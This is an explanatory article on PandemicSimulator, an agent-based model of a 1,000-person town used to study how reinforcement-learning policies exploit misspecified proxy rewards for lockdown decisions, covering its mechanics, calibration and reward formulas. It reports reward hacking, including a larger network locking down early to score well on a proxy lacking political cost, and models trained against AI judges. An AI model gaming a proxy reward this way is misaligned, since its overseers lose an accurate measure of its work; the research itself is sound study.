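# PandemicSimulator as a test of proxy rewards for lockdown decisions

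## Why a simulated epidemic is used to study wrong rewards

PandemicSimulator is an open-source computer model of a small town in an epidemic. It is agent-based, meaning it follows each resident separately through home, work, school and shops, and the disease spreads through the contacts they make there. Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues introduced it in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (2020) so that a learning program could take the role of the town's government and work out when to tighten or relax a lockdown.

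Within about a year, researchers in AI safety (the study of how AI systems cause unintended harm and how to prevent it) were also using the town to study the effects of wrong goals. They train the simulated government on a goal that is wrong in a known way, then measure how much damage the error does.

### How a program learns to run a lockdown

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. In Kompella and colleagues' task, the program receives the town's aggregate test results and the number of people in hospital at the end of each simulated day. It then moves the lockdown up a stage, moves it down a stage or leaves it where it is. The five stages run from 0 (no restrictions) to 4 (the strictest). The simulator runs the next day, and a formula written by the designers turns the result into a single number, the reward.

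Researchers use "policy" to mean a function from what the government observes to what it does next, and a learned policy is one produced by training. The word is awkward here because the simulation imitates public policy, meaning the measures that real governments adopt.

Training searches for the learned policy with the highest total reward over a whole run. If *r*₀ is the reward on the first day, *r*₁ the reward on the second and so on, the total is

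*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A value just below 1 makes distant days count slightly less than near ones. Adding up the days matters a great deal in an epidemic. Closing the schools today lowers today's reward, because restrictions carry a cost, but it may raise the reward some weeks later by keeping the hospital from overflowing. A program that looked only one day ahead would have no reason to do it. Kompella and colleagues let each run last 120 simulated days, reset the town, and repeated this for roughly a million training steps.

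The reward formula is the program's only information about what the designers want from a lockdown, so anything they care about but leave out of the formula does not affect the result.

### What the formula leaves out

Suppose the people of the town want to stay healthy, keep their livelihoods, and avoid restrictions they see no reason for. Illness and closures are fairly easy to count, but public resentment is much harder, so the designers leave it out and train the program on health and the economy alone.

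In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained neural networks of different sizes on the two-part formula and compared the results. The larger network raised restrictions earlier than the smaller one, while there were still few visible signs of infection, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It therefore scored very well on the formula it was trained on. But it did worse than the smaller network on a second formula, which included a term for political cost. The researchers reasoned that restrictions without clear signs of an epidemic may provoke unrest.

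The true reward is the formula that the experimenters treat as what people really want. In this example, it covers health, the economy and political cost. The proxy reward is the formula that the program trains on, which here lacks the political term. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) briefly defines reward hacking as a program performing well on the proxy reward and poorly on the true one. Researchers disagree about how poorly the program must perform to count, and about what standard to compare it with.

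"Hacking" is a slightly misleading name, because the simulated government does what the proxy rewards. It doesn't break into anything, and it isn't cheating on the true reward, which it never receives. If there is a mistake, the designers made it when they wrote the proxy formula.

Designers may knowingly train on an incomplete formula because, according to Pan and colleagues, a proxy is often easier to measure or optimize than the real goal. For example, the engineers of a video recommendation service may want users to be better off, but train on viewing time because well-being is hard to measure. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) adds the problem of choosing weights. A reward for a self-driving car would have to cover arrival time, passenger comfort and traffic law, among other things, and somebody would have to decide how many minutes of delay a smoother ride is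 worth.

Designers' forgetfulness is not the only source of wrong rewards, because even a detailed description of the goal may not lead to a formula that captures it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested something close to this in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, with the lockdown task as one of three cases. One language model read the program code of the true reward and described it in plain words, in more detail than a human official could be expected to supply. A second model then wrote a reward formula from the description. For the lockdown reward that balances restrictions against infections, the formula's ranking of simulated runs had little relation to the ranking under the true reward. Asking for preferences between pairs of imagined epidemics worked better.

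### Why the test needs a known true reward

If a real government trained such a program on health and economic data and the learned policy scored very well, the score would not show whether the policy was good, because it would come from the proxy, which might itself be wrong. To find out what the proxy missed, someone would need a second measure that includes it, and outside the laboratory there usually isn't one. Pan and colleagues note that in applications such as epidemic response, people may observe the true reward only occasionally or never. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill state that no ground-truth reward function would exist in real use.

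In a simulation, the experimenters can write two formulas, declare one the true reward, and train the program on the other, the proxy. They then score the same simulated epidemics with both formulas to measure what the proxy missed. The only uncertainty in that measurement comes from chance differences between runs, which they can reduce by averaging over more runs.

Researchers who study language models can rarely measure the true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines the true objective as unobserved and describes training as relying on a proxy built from human ratings, AI ratings or automatic checks. The best available substitute for the true reward is often a better proxy. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the experimenters trained models against one AI judge and then rescored the answers with a panel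 of three stronger ones (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), giving credit on a criterion only where all three agreed. They rightly call the panel "a stronger reference, not ground truth". If the panel and the training judge both miss an error, it never shows up in the gap between their scores. This cannot happen in the simulated town, because its experimenters wrote the true reward and can compute it exactly.

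Knowing the true reward also lets researchers simulate human feedback and measure how well a method works. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, developed a method that corrects a flawed proxy by asking which of two runs is better. Collecting enough judgements from human experts would have cost too much, so they generated the answers from the true reward, with some random error added. They also trained a program directly on the true reward and used it to set their scoring scale. A score of 1 means as good as that program, and a score of 0 means no better than a reference policy that imitates real-world measures.

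### From a reopening tool to a safety test

Peter Stone's team built PandemicSimulator to study the decisions governments faced during COVID-19, not to study wrong rewards. Stone, who leads Sony AI's American branch and teaches at the University of Texas at Austin, describes its origins in Sony AI's *The Challenge to Create a Pandemic Simulator* (2021). In the spring of 2020 he attended meetings of the university's COVID-19 modelling group, led by the epidemiologist Lauren Meyers. He came to see managing an epidemic as a sequential decision problem, in which each day's measures affect the problems of later days. Reinforcement learning is designed for such problems, but it needs a great deal of trial and error, and nobody can test lockdowns on a real population to see which ones fail. Stone's team knew of no existing simulator detailed enough for the decisions governments were facing, so they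 built their own.

Kompella and colleagues presented the result at a symposium in November 2020. *Agent-Based Markov Modeling for Improved COVID-19 Mitigation Policies*, a longer journal article by Capobianco, Kompella and colleagues, followed in August 2021 and added a method for estimating which individuals were infected. The aim throughout was to find good ways of reopening. In the 2020 experiments, the learned policy beat the best hand-written schedule, a strict lockdown followed by a slow release in ten-day steps, on every measure the team reported. In their ethics statement, the team describe the work as a proof of concept and warn that using the simulator for real decisions would first require calibrating it to the community with the help of local experts.

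The original PandemicSimulator reward penalized patients beyond hospital capacity, the severity of restrictions and, slightly, changing the stage of restrictions too often. It left out public resistance, which was a reasonable simplification for the original study's purpose. A year later, researchers were studying much the same omission.

Pan and colleagues first presented their work at a NeurIPS workshop in 2021 and published the full paper at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, in 2022. They wanted to study reward hacking systematically instead of relying on scattered anecdotes, so they wrote nine proxy rewards for four existing environments: the lockdown task, a traffic simulator, a simulator of blood glucose in diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. Of the two proxies for the lockdown task, one gives too little weight to health and the other leaves out political cost. The true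 reward fell with five of the nine proxies, including the one that leaves out political cost but not the one that gives too little weight to health.

Later researchers mostly kept the lockdown, traffic and glucose tasks and dropped the game, perhaps because neither of the Riverraid proxies had led to a fall in true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues used the lockdown task to test a new definition of reward hacking and a way to prevent it by keeping the learned policy close to one already known to behave acceptably. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) built on that work in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, with a method that prepares the policy for the worst true reward compatible with a given degree of correlation with the proxy. The simulated town has also been used to test decision-making in general, with no wrong reward involved. In *When are LLMs Sufficient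 Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) had a language model write lockdown rules as short programs and revise them based on the results. This took less than a sixtieth of the simulated experience that a standard learning algorithm needed.

### Why lockdowns suit the purpose

One reason to use a simulated epidemic is that the goals conflict. When Kompella and colleagues ran the town without any restrictions, everybody caught the disease, infections peaked around day 25, and the number of critically ill people far exceeded the ten available beds. Stricter stages reduced the peak and the deaths but cost more. No setting is best on every count, so the ranking of lockdowns depends on the weights in the reward formula, and a wrong weight or a missing term can change which lockdown ranks first.

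The effects of lockdown decisions also arrive late. People who catch the virus today fall critically ill only after some time, if at all, and a reopening that looks successful can lead to a second wave. Even the slow, stepwise reopening in the 2020 experiments had one, right after the town returned to stage 0. The government sees only imperfect test results and hospital numbers, which in the simulator both understate the true spread and lag behind it. An observer therefore cannot easily tell whether an early lockdown is wise or needless when it begins, which makes an error in the reward hard to catch by watching.

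A designer might plausibly leave public acceptance out of the reward, since hospitals and laboratories don't report it daily. The flaw in such a reward is less obvious than the flaws in toy examples. Wider research on epidemic control gives some reason to think the problem is real. *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* (2025) cites a review of 20 studies that applied reinforcement learning to COVID-19, in which reward design was one of the recurring difficulties.

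A goal that is hard to measure is also hard to write into the true reward. The experimenters have to choose a formula, and it may not capture the goal accurately even though it is called "true". Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill report that the flawed proxy leads to heavy restrictions that stay in place even when infections are low. A year later, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill tested their method on two alternative true rewards for the same town, and one of them favours strict, steady restrictions even when infections are low. This was reasonable for their study, which asked whether a method could recover whatever goal it was given, but it means that the same lockdown can count as a failure in one experiment and a success in another.

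Anyone who runs or judges such a test therefore has to ask whether the learned policy did something bad, and whether the true reward fairly represents what governments weigh. A clear answer to the first question is of little use without an answer to the second. If people turn out to accept early restrictions readily, for example, then the larger network in Pan and colleagues' experiment learned a good policy, and the error was in the formula for political cost.

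## Setting up the simulated town

A lockdown's score under either the true reward or the proxy depends on how the virus spreads in the simulated town and how much each restriction slows it.

Epidemiologists often use compartmental models, which divide a population into groups, such as the infected and the recovered, and calculate how many people move from one group to the next. These models treat everyone in a group as identical. Kompella and colleagues wanted a school closure or a limit on gatherings to change who meets whom, so they simulated each person individually. They set the rules for how people meet and infect each other, and the epidemic curve results from those rules.

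### One day in a town of 1,000

The standard town has 1,000 residents, 300 homes, five offices, one school, one hospital, four grocery stores, four other shops and four hair salons. The simulator draws ages from the US population and marks each resident as high risk or of normal health. It then sorts them into children, working adults and retirees and assigns them to homes. Retirees live by themselves in 15% of households, and each of the remaining households has at least one working adult.

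A day has 24 hourly steps, and people can change location at each one. Working adults have a fixed workplace, and children attend school eight hours a day, five days a week. Adults visit a grocery store and another shop once a week and a hair salon once a month. Each home also hosts a five-hour party once a month that is open to anyone. These parties represent concerts, sports events and all other gatherings.

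Each hour, the simulator samples which people in the same building meet, using separate contact rates between workers, between workers and visitors, and between visitors for each type of place. Kompella and colleagues give the example of a place with 10 workers, 20 visitors and rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4. In one hour, a worker there meets on average 5 colleagues and 6 visitors, while a visitor meets 3 workers and 8 other visitors. The rate between office colleagues is only 0.1, but contacts increase with the number of people present, so each worker in an office of 100 still meets about ten colleagues an hour.

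In any given hour, each resident obeys the rules with probability 0.99, so about a fifth of residents break a rule at least once in 24 hours. This probability is a fixed setting that does not fall when a lockdown drags on or when people see no reason for it. Public resistance therefore has no effect on the simulated epidemic, and it counts against a lockdown only if the experimenters include it in the reward.

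### From a contact to an infection

At the end of each day, the simulator works out who has caught the virus. Every infectious person *k* has a spread rate *a*ₖ, the probability of passing on the virus in a single contact. The simulator draws these rates from a bell curve with a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, cut off at both ends, so some people are more contagious than others. A healthy person escapes infection only by escaping it at every contact, which gives

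probability of infection today = 1 − ∏ (1 − *a*ₖ)

where the product runs over all contacts with infectious people in the day's 24 hours. Someone who meets the same infectious colleague in three different hours has three chances of catching the virus.

An office worker who has 5 infectious contacts an hour for 8 hours, each with a spread rate of 0.03, has 40 such contacts and an infection risk of 1 − 0.97⁴⁰, or about 70%. This is an extreme case that would occur near the height of an unchecked epidemic. With one infectious contact an hour, the risk would be about 22%.

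Masks multiply the spread rate by 0.6 and better hygiene multiplies it by 0.8. If the two effects combine, the rate falls from 0.03 to 0.0144 and the office worker's risk to about 44%. If social distancing also halves the number of contacts, the risk falls to about 25%.

After infection, each person follows a modified form of the standard SEIR model, whose four states are susceptible, exposed, infected and recovered. An exposed person carries the virus but cannot yet pass it on. This lasts between 1.9 and 3.9 days, typically 2.9. The modification splits the infected state into several. An infected person is first infectious without symptoms, for 2.3 days on average. After that, 57% develop symptoms and the rest never do. Most people in both groups recover after about four more days, and those who recover do not catch the virus again. The simulated town has no vaccine.

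The share of people with symptoms who become critical cases is below 0.1% for children, 4.7% for people aged 18 to 49 and 25.5% for those aged 65 and over. Within each age group, it is about ten times higher for high-risk people than for the rest. Critical cases need a hospital bed about six days after their first symptoms and roughly eleven days after infection, so a new restriction does little to reduce demand for beds in its first week and a half.

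When the hospital's ten beds are full, further critical cases don't get a bed and are much more likely to die. The model sets their risk of death at about twice that of hospital patients of the same age for people aged 65 and over, and at least seven times for those aged 18 to 49. Exceeding hospital capacity therefore causes more deaths in the simulation as well as lowering the reward.

### The five stages

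Kompella and colleagues bundled the restrictions into five stages, similar to those that real cities announced in 2020. The last column of the table applies each stage to the office worker above, assuming that the worker and their coworkers follow the rules and that the same number of them are infectious at every stage. Social distancing has a value between 0 and 1, and the simulator multiplies all contact rates by 1 minus that value.

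| Stage | Stay home if sick, better hygiene | Masks | Social distancing | Largest gathering (for high-risk people) | Closed | Office worker's daily risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | no | none | no limit | nothing | 70% |
| 1 | yes | no | none | 50 (25) | nothing | 62% |
| 2 | yes | yes | 0.3 | 25 (10) | school, hair salons | 33% |
| 3 | yes | yes | 0.5 | 0 (0) | school, hair salons | 25% |
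| 4 | yes | yes | 0.7 | 0 (0) | school, hair salons, offices, retail shops | none at work |

The steps between stages are uneven. Moving from stage 1 to stage 2 adds masks, distancing and the school closure, and nearly halves the office worker's risk. Stage 3 closes nothing further. Only stage 4 closes the offices, and grocery stores stay open at every stage.

The government can only choose among these stages and move one step a day, so it cannot require masks while leaving the school open, and it needs four days to go from no restrictions to the strictest stage. Kompella and colleagues also assume that the government takes no action until at least five people are infected. Learned policies can therefore differ only in when they move between stages, and the reward penalizes each stage as a whole, regardless of which restrictions it contains.

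### What the government sees

The government receives test results instead of the true infection count, and these results cover only part of the town. Each day, the town tests a random 2% of residents without symptoms, 30% of those with symptoms, and every critical case. The tests are very accurate, with a false positive rate of 0.1% and a false negative rate of 1%.

Most of the error in the government's data therefore comes from people who are never tested. Someone who never develops symptoms is infectious for a little over six days and, at 2% a day, has about a 12% chance of being tested in that time, compared with about 76% for someone who has symptoms for four days. People who have already tested positive have only a 3.3% daily chance of another test, so the government can also take weeks to learn that they have recovered.

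In its projections for Austin, the UT COVID-19 Consortium (2020), a University of Texas modelling group, assumed that 44% of COVID-19 transmission happens in the early phase without symptoms. A government that waits for symptoms to appear or hospital beds to fill is responding to infections from one or two weeks earlier.

Kompella and colleagues made one exception to the secrecy during training. Their learning method uses two neural networks, an actor that chooses the stage changes and a critic that helps the actor improve by estimating how well things are likely to go. The critic received the true infection counts, while the actor received only the test summary and the current stage. The critic isn't needed after training, so the actor then runs the town using only information a government could have.

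Pan and colleagues likewise gave their program the test results but not the true counts. In one experiment, they made the program more or less capable by varying the share of the population tested at random, without changing its neural network. This setting matters when comparing studies that use the town, because a policy trained with more testing can respond to outbreaks that another would miss.

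The simulator can also trace contacts, which lets the government learn whom an infected person met over the last few days and test those contacts or ask them to stay home. Kompella and colleagues found that tracing helped most when testing was frequent and the contact history was long. Testing everyone every day and isolating all who tested positive often eliminated the disease, although false negatives sometimes let it keep spreading slowly.

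### Runs at a fixed stage

Before training anything, Kompella and colleagues checked that the town behaved sensibly. They let the epidemic start at stage 0, then switched to one of the five stages and kept it there, with 30 runs per stage. Each run used a different random seed, the number that determines all the chance events in a run. The epidemic was worst without restrictions, peaking near day 25, and each stricter stage made it milder, as one would hope.

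To see how the restrictions worked, the team also drew a network of each day's meetings and counted its separate clusters. There were many clusters at stage 4 and at weekends, so an infection in one could not spread directly to the others that day. On weekdays at the other four stages there were few clusters, and the number differed little between stages, which surprised the team. Offices are a likely reason, because they bring together people from many households and only stage 4 closes them. Stages 2 and 3 appear to work mainly by making meetings fewer and safer, without breaking up the network.

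A second set of checks varied the settings. Higher spread rates produced earlier and higher peaks, and deaths rose roughly in proportion. Lower contact rates also reduced deaths, but not in proportion. Kompella and colleagues attribute this to the town's small size, because almost everybody is within two contacts of someone infected unless contact rates fall a long way. Limiting the size of parties had the weakest effect, because people kept meeting everywhere else.

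These checks show that the parts of the model have effects in the expected directions, but not that the effects are the right size. Whether the sizes are right depends on where the model's numbers come from.

### Where the numbers come from

The simulator's best-supported settings are those for the course of the disease. Kompella and colleagues took most of these from published studies, including the 57% share of infected people who have symptoms, which is based on data from Iceland. The length of hospital stays and the time from admission to death come from hospital data in Austin, Texas.

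The settings for daily life have much weaker support. Epidemiologists on the team vetted them, but the paper gives "our best guess" as the source for the contact rates, the testing rates, the effect of hygiene and most of the town's layout. It cites no measurements for the distancing values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7.

The reward depends on the number of hospital beds, which the team set at ten using French Red Cross guidance of 8 to 11 beds per 1,000 people. They also cite a count of 924,107 beds in the whole United States, or fewer than three per 1,000. The simulator's ten beds are meant to represent intensive care, so the town is very well equipped by American standards. With a more typical number, the hospital would overflow much sooner, and early restrictions would be worth more under any reward that penalizes overflow.

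The team calibrated the model by adjusting the remaining parameter, the spread rate, until the simulation matched real data. They chose data from Sweden because it had imposed the fewest restrictions in the first wave, so the virus had spread there with the least interference. After a coarse search over mean spread rates from 0.01 to 0.03, they chose 0.03, because deaths in the town then peaked after about 30 days, as they did in the Swedish data.

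This is a loose fit. The value they chose is the highest they tried, so a higher one might have fitted better. They matched the timing of the peak, which is little evidence that its height is right. And since they picked Sweden for its lack of restrictions, the comparison could not test how accurately the simulator models the effect of restrictions, which matters most for a program in charge of a lockdown. The team acknowledge that they calibrated the model mainly to show that it could be done.

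Capobianco and colleagues re-estimated the mean spread rate for the 2021 journal article, using a better search method and a different target, the roughly ten weeks that Swedish hospital admissions took to peak. The new value was 0.0206, almost a third lower than before, which would make the office worker's risk at stage 0 about 57% instead of 70%. They scaled both hospital curves to the same height before comparing them, and ignored the period after the peak because it reflects changes in behaviour that the model leaves out.

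Two details in the article suggest that the calibration is still unsettled. The article again describes an unrestricted epidemic as peaking around day 25, which is hard to reconcile with a hospital peak at ten weeks, even allowing for the delay between infection and admission. Sweden's mild measures, which the calibration run presumably included, would explain part of the gap. The team also changed Sweden's distancing value from 0.7 in 2020, the same as in the town's strictest stage, to 0.002 in 2021, which is practically no distancing. The 0.7 may be a mistake. But if two versions of the same model can differ this much on how far Swedes reduced their contacts, the data do not determine the effect of distancing.

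Pan and colleagues state that the town's population and infection settings, including the proportion of adults, the number of hospitals, the random testing rate and the infection rate, are based on data from Austin. According to the original documentation, none of those four comes from Austin. The proportion of adults comes from American age data, the hospital's capacity follows the French guidance, the testing rate is a guess and the infection rate comes from the comparison with Sweden. Apart from the hospital data, the connection to Austin is mostly through the people involved. The UT COVID-19 Consortium's model of the city uses the same 2.9 days before a person becomes infectious and the same 2.3 days before symptoms, but the simulator's values come from general studies of the disease.

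Such gaps matter less in a test of wrong rewards than in a forecast, because an error in the spread rate affects both the true reward and the proxy. The error can still change the result, because how much a program gains by locking down early depends on how fast the virus spreads and how late the warning signs come. A policy that is worthwhile at a spread rate of 0.03 may not be at 0.02. A study that reports reward hacking in this town would be more convincing if the result held at both values.

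### What the 2021 version added

Besides the new spread rate, Capobianco and colleagues added two restaurants and two bars, which close at stage 3 and above, and divided the school into ten classes. They also made testing and tracing more realistic by adding an optional cap on the number of tests and a setting for how many people take part in tracing by phone.

The largest addition is a method for estimating which residents are infected from their test results, symptoms and contacts. It uses a hidden Markov model, a statistical tool for tracking something that can't be observed directly.

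The method keeps one probability of infection for each resident and updates it daily. It first lowers every probability a little, because people recover. Next it raises the probability for anyone who has tested positive or has symptoms, and lowers it for everyone else. It then passes risk along contacts, so if a resident spent hours with a probable case, the method raises that resident's probability. Finally, it scales all the probabilities so that they add up to the estimated number of infected people in town. Contacts count for less as they get older, so the government does not have to store a full record of who met whom.

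Capobianco and colleagues tested the new method in a simulated town of 4,000, with 40 tests a day and at most 80 people a day sent into two weeks of isolation. The best simple alternative, which ranked people by known exposure and symptoms, led to a peak of 529 simultaneous infections. The new method roughly halved that peak, but this required full contact tracing. When the government knew only where people lived, worked or went to school, the peak fell much less, from 591 to about 490.

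The lockdown task does not use these estimates. Its learned policy still receives only totals for the whole town, and it can restrict either everyone or no one. It therefore cannot isolate just the few hundred people most likely to be infected, which could slow an epidemic with less economic damage than closing every office. This makes the conflict between health and the economy sharper than it would be for a government that could target its measures.

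### Town size and running time

Simulating one hour in the town of 1,000 takes about 25 milliseconds on a single core of an ordinary desktop processor. A full run of 120 days takes a little over a minute, and 30 runs take a little over half an hour. Kompella and colleagues report that training took about four hours. In the 2021 version, which used larger neural networks and about twice as many training steps, it took about ten hours.

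| Residents | Time per simulated hour | Time per 120-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 25.4 milliseconds | 1.2 minutes |
| 2,000 | 57.9 milliseconds | 2.8 minutes |
| 4,000 | 138.5 milliseconds | 6.6 minutes |
| 10,000 | 500 milliseconds | 24 minutes |

Simulating ten times as many people takes about twenty times as long, so nearly all the experiments use the small town of 1,000. In informal trials, Kompella and colleagues found that its results generally agreed with those for larger towns as long as they scaled the other settings in proportion. Capobianco and colleagues caution that simulating larger populations realistically would require a model of how particular places are connected. The simulator doesn't have one, so its town of 10,000 is more like a large village than a small city.

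The town takes little computing power to run, which makes it practical for safety research, where a single comparison may require dozens of trained policies. The simulator also works with OpenAI Gym, a common standard for connecting learning programs to simulated tasks, so researchers can swap in their own learning algorithm or reward formula without rebuilding the town. They can change other settings just as easily. Pan and colleagues list a run length of 200 steps for the lockdown task, while the original runs for 120 days. A longer run leaves more time for a second wave and for the harms of a lockdown to add up, so scores from two studies are comparable only if both use the same run length and reward.

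## Writing the true reward and its proxies

Researchers have scored lockdowns in the simulated town with at least three reward formulas. Kompella and colleagues wrote the original in 2020. In 2022, Pan and colleagues wrote a true reward that includes political cost, and two proxies for it. Later studies by Laidlaw and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues use a sum of four weighted terms, which may be the 2022 true reward described in more detail.

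These formulas measure illness differently, so a weight or score from one doesn't apply to another. It is easy to make that mistake because they all weigh illness against restrictions. Only the 2020 formula is published in full.

### The original reward, worked by hand

Kompella and colleagues calculate each day's reward as

*r* = −0.4 × max((*n* − *C*)/*C*, 0) − 0.1 × (*s*/4)^1.5 − 0.02 × |*s* − *s*′|

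where *n* is the number of critical cases, *C* is the hospital capacity, *s* is today's stage and *s*′ is yesterday's. The "max" sets the first term to zero whenever the hospital has enough beds. Every term is a penalty, so the best possible daily reward is 0. The government gets it by staying at stage 0 with no more than ten critical cases.

Because the exponent is 1.5, each further stage lowers the reward by more than the one before. The last column of the table gives the number of patients above capacity who would lower the day's reward by as much as each stage does.

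| Stage | Cost per day | Extra cost over the stage below | Equivalent patients above capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 0.023 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.065 | 0.030 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.035 | 2.5 |

Suppose the town has 15 critical cases and 10 beds, and has been at stage 3 since at least yesterday. The hospital is 50% over capacity, which subtracts 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 from the day's score. Stage 3 subtracts another 0.065, for a total of −0.265. With 10 critical cases instead of 15, the score would be −0.065.

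Each patient above capacity therefore lowers the reward by 0.04 a day, and a day at stage 4 lowers it by as much as 2.5 such patients. Compared with stage 0, a day at stage 4 raises the total reward only if it keeps at least three people from going without a bed for a day. Over a whole run, 120 days at stage 4 lower the reward by 12 before discounting, the same as 300 patient-days above capacity, for example 30 patients too many for ten days.

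The formula doesn't penalize illness while the hospital is below capacity, so a day with ten critical cases scores the same as a day with none. It also leaves out infections and deaths. Because a patient who dies is no longer a critical case, a quick death is penalized less than a slow recovery when the hospital is overfull. This is a side effect of designing the formula to prevent hospital overflow, and it would matter in any study that treated the formula as a full measure of public health.

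The penalty for changing stage affects which lockdown scores best, though Kompella and colleagues call it a small shaping reward, meaning one that steers training, and added it to discourage frequent changes. Going from stage 4 to stage 3 for a single day reduces the penalty for restrictions by 0.035 but adds 0.04 for the two moves, so the score falls. A two-day drop reduces the restriction penalty by 0.07, so the score rises, provided that the drop causes no extra hospital cases. Between stages 1 and 0, where the daily reduction is only 0.0125, a drop has to last at least four days to raise the score.

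The team describe their mapping from stages to costs as arbitrary and say that real policymakers would replace it with actual economic costs. They also call it linear, but its exponent makes it nonlinear. With a linear mapping, stage 1 would cost 0.025 a day, twice as much as it does now, while stage 4 would still cost 0.1, so mild restrictions would have less of a cost advantage over strict ones.

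### From hospital overflow to infections

Pan and colleagues describe the proxy without political cost as a linear combination of the number of infections and the severity of social distancing. The true reward adds political cost to these two. Their other proxy includes all three but gives too little weight to health. They don't give the weights for any of the three formulas. The appendix they cite for full details of their nine tasks has plots of scores and correlations but no reward formulas.

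Counting infections instead of patients above capacity changes which lockdowns score well. Under the original formula, a government can let the virus spread as fast as the ten hospital beds allow. People in the simulated town don't catch the disease twice, so a steady flow of infections that never fills the hospital eventually ends the epidemic, and the government is penalized only for the restrictions needed to keep that flow steady. If every infection carries a penalty, this plan incurs a large one, and keeping the virus rare from the start may be better.

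The newer health term therefore gives a program more reason to lock down early, whether or not the formula includes the political term. The true reward and its proxy can still be compared, because both contain the same health term. But the missing political term may not be the only cause of early lockdowns in the later experiments. A program trained on hospital overflow, also without the political term, might wait longer.

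Researchers can even reasonably disagree about which of two formulas to call the true reward. In the blood glucose task, Pan and colleagues take the viewpoint of a patient with little money, so they treat the expected cost of treatment as the true reward and a medical measure of risk as the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues use the same simulator but treat health risk as the true reward and include the cost of insulin in the proxy.

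### The political term

The three safety papers describe political cost in words and give no formula for it. Pan and colleagues tie it to strict restrictions while public signs of the epidemic, such as intensive-care use, are low. Laidlaw and colleagues mention only a political cost of certain decisions, and Liu and colleagues list a political component with a weight of 10. Repeating the test requires taking the formula from the code released with the papers.

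The 2022 description does imply something about the form of the term. Political cost depends on two things at once: how strict the restrictions are and how visible the epidemic is. A simple formula with this property would be

political cost = (*s*/4) × (1 − min(*n*/*C*, 1))

This formula is only an illustration, and the released code may do something quite different. Under this formula, the penalty for a given restriction shrinks as the hospital fills with critical cases. For stage 3, the penalty is 0.75 with no critical cases, 0.375 with five, and zero once the hospital is full.

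The description leaves open several choices that could change the result of a test. The first is what counts as a visible sign. If the political term depends on hospital numbers, the penalty for a lockdown stays high until people fall critically ill, about eleven days after infection. If it depends on reported test results, a government could lower the penalty simply by testing more, because extra testing makes an early lockdown look justified sooner. If it depends on the true number of infections, the simulated public reacts to infections that the simulated government hasn't detected.

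Another choice is whether the political penalty builds up over time. People might accept two weeks at stage 3 and resent the third month, but a term calculated from a single day's figures would treat both alike. The description also includes a political penalty only for resentment of restrictions, though a government that let the hospital overflow at stage 0 would presumably become unpopular too.

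### Reading the weights 10, 0.1 and 0.01

Liu and colleagues list the terms and weights of the later version and state that they follow the setup of Laidlaw and colleagues.

| Term | Weight in the proxy | Weight in the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Infections | 10 | 10 |
| Political cost | absent | 10 |
| Stage | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Changes of stage | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The weights alone don't show that this government cares a hundred times more about infections than about restrictions, because each weight multiplies a quantity whose scale also matters.

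If the infection term is the share of residents infected, between 0 and 1, and the stage term also runs from 0 to 1, as it does in the original formula, then ten infected people in a town of 1,000 lower the reward by 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, the same as a day at stage 4. If the infection term is instead a head count and the weights stay the same, those ten people lower the reward by 10 × 10 = 100, as much as a thousand days at stage 4. Any restriction that prevented a single infection would then be worth imposing.

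The infection term in the proxy reward is probably a share of the population rather than a head count. Laidlaw and colleagues report that the proxy reward in the pandemic environment has a standard deviation of 0.08, which is how much it typically varies when the government follows their base policy. With a head count, one more infected person would change the day's reward by 10, or 125 times that amount. A share of the population would fit the reported figure far better, unless the code rescales the total afterwards. If the term is a share, infections and restrictions may affect the proxy by similar amounts, despite the hundredfold difference in their weights.

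This reasoning doesn't establish the scale of the political term, because the 0.08 belongs to the proxy, which doesn't include that term. If political cost runs from 0 to 1, a single day at its maximum lowers the true reward by 10, as much as 100 days at stage 4. The true reward would then mostly measure political cost, and the proxy would omit nearly everything that determines the score. If political cost usually stays around 0.01, its daily penalty is about the same as the penalty for a day at stage 4, and the proxy omits one concern among several. These would be very different tests, and the published weight of 10 is compatible with both.

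The penalty for changing stage can matter even when its weight is small. If the stage and change terms keep their original scale, the later weight of 0.01 halves the penalty for each move. Going from stage 4 to stage 3 for one day then adds 0.02 in change penalties and removes 0.035 in stage penalties, so it lowers the combined penalty, which it didn't do under the original formula.

Experimenters could clear up most of this with little effort. They could run the base policy 30 times, record each term on each day, multiply it by its weight and report how much each weighted term varies. Readers could then see which terms affect the score most.

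Liu and colleagues standardize the total reward by subtracting the average that their reference policy achieves and dividing by the standard deviation under that policy. This puts different rewards on a common scale, which makes totals easier to compare but doesn't show how much each term contributed. One of their training methods also puts the separate terms on a common scale before it searches for the worst plausible set of weights. The weights it finds apply to the rescaled terms, so they aren't directly comparable with 10, 0.1 and 0.01.

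The discount factor also acts as a weight, but on time instead of on a particular harm. Both later studies set it to 0.99. A harm on the last day then counts about 30% as much as the same harm on the first day in a 120-day run, and about 13% as much in a 200-day run. A policy that delays a wave of infections by two months therefore scores better, even if the wave is just as large.

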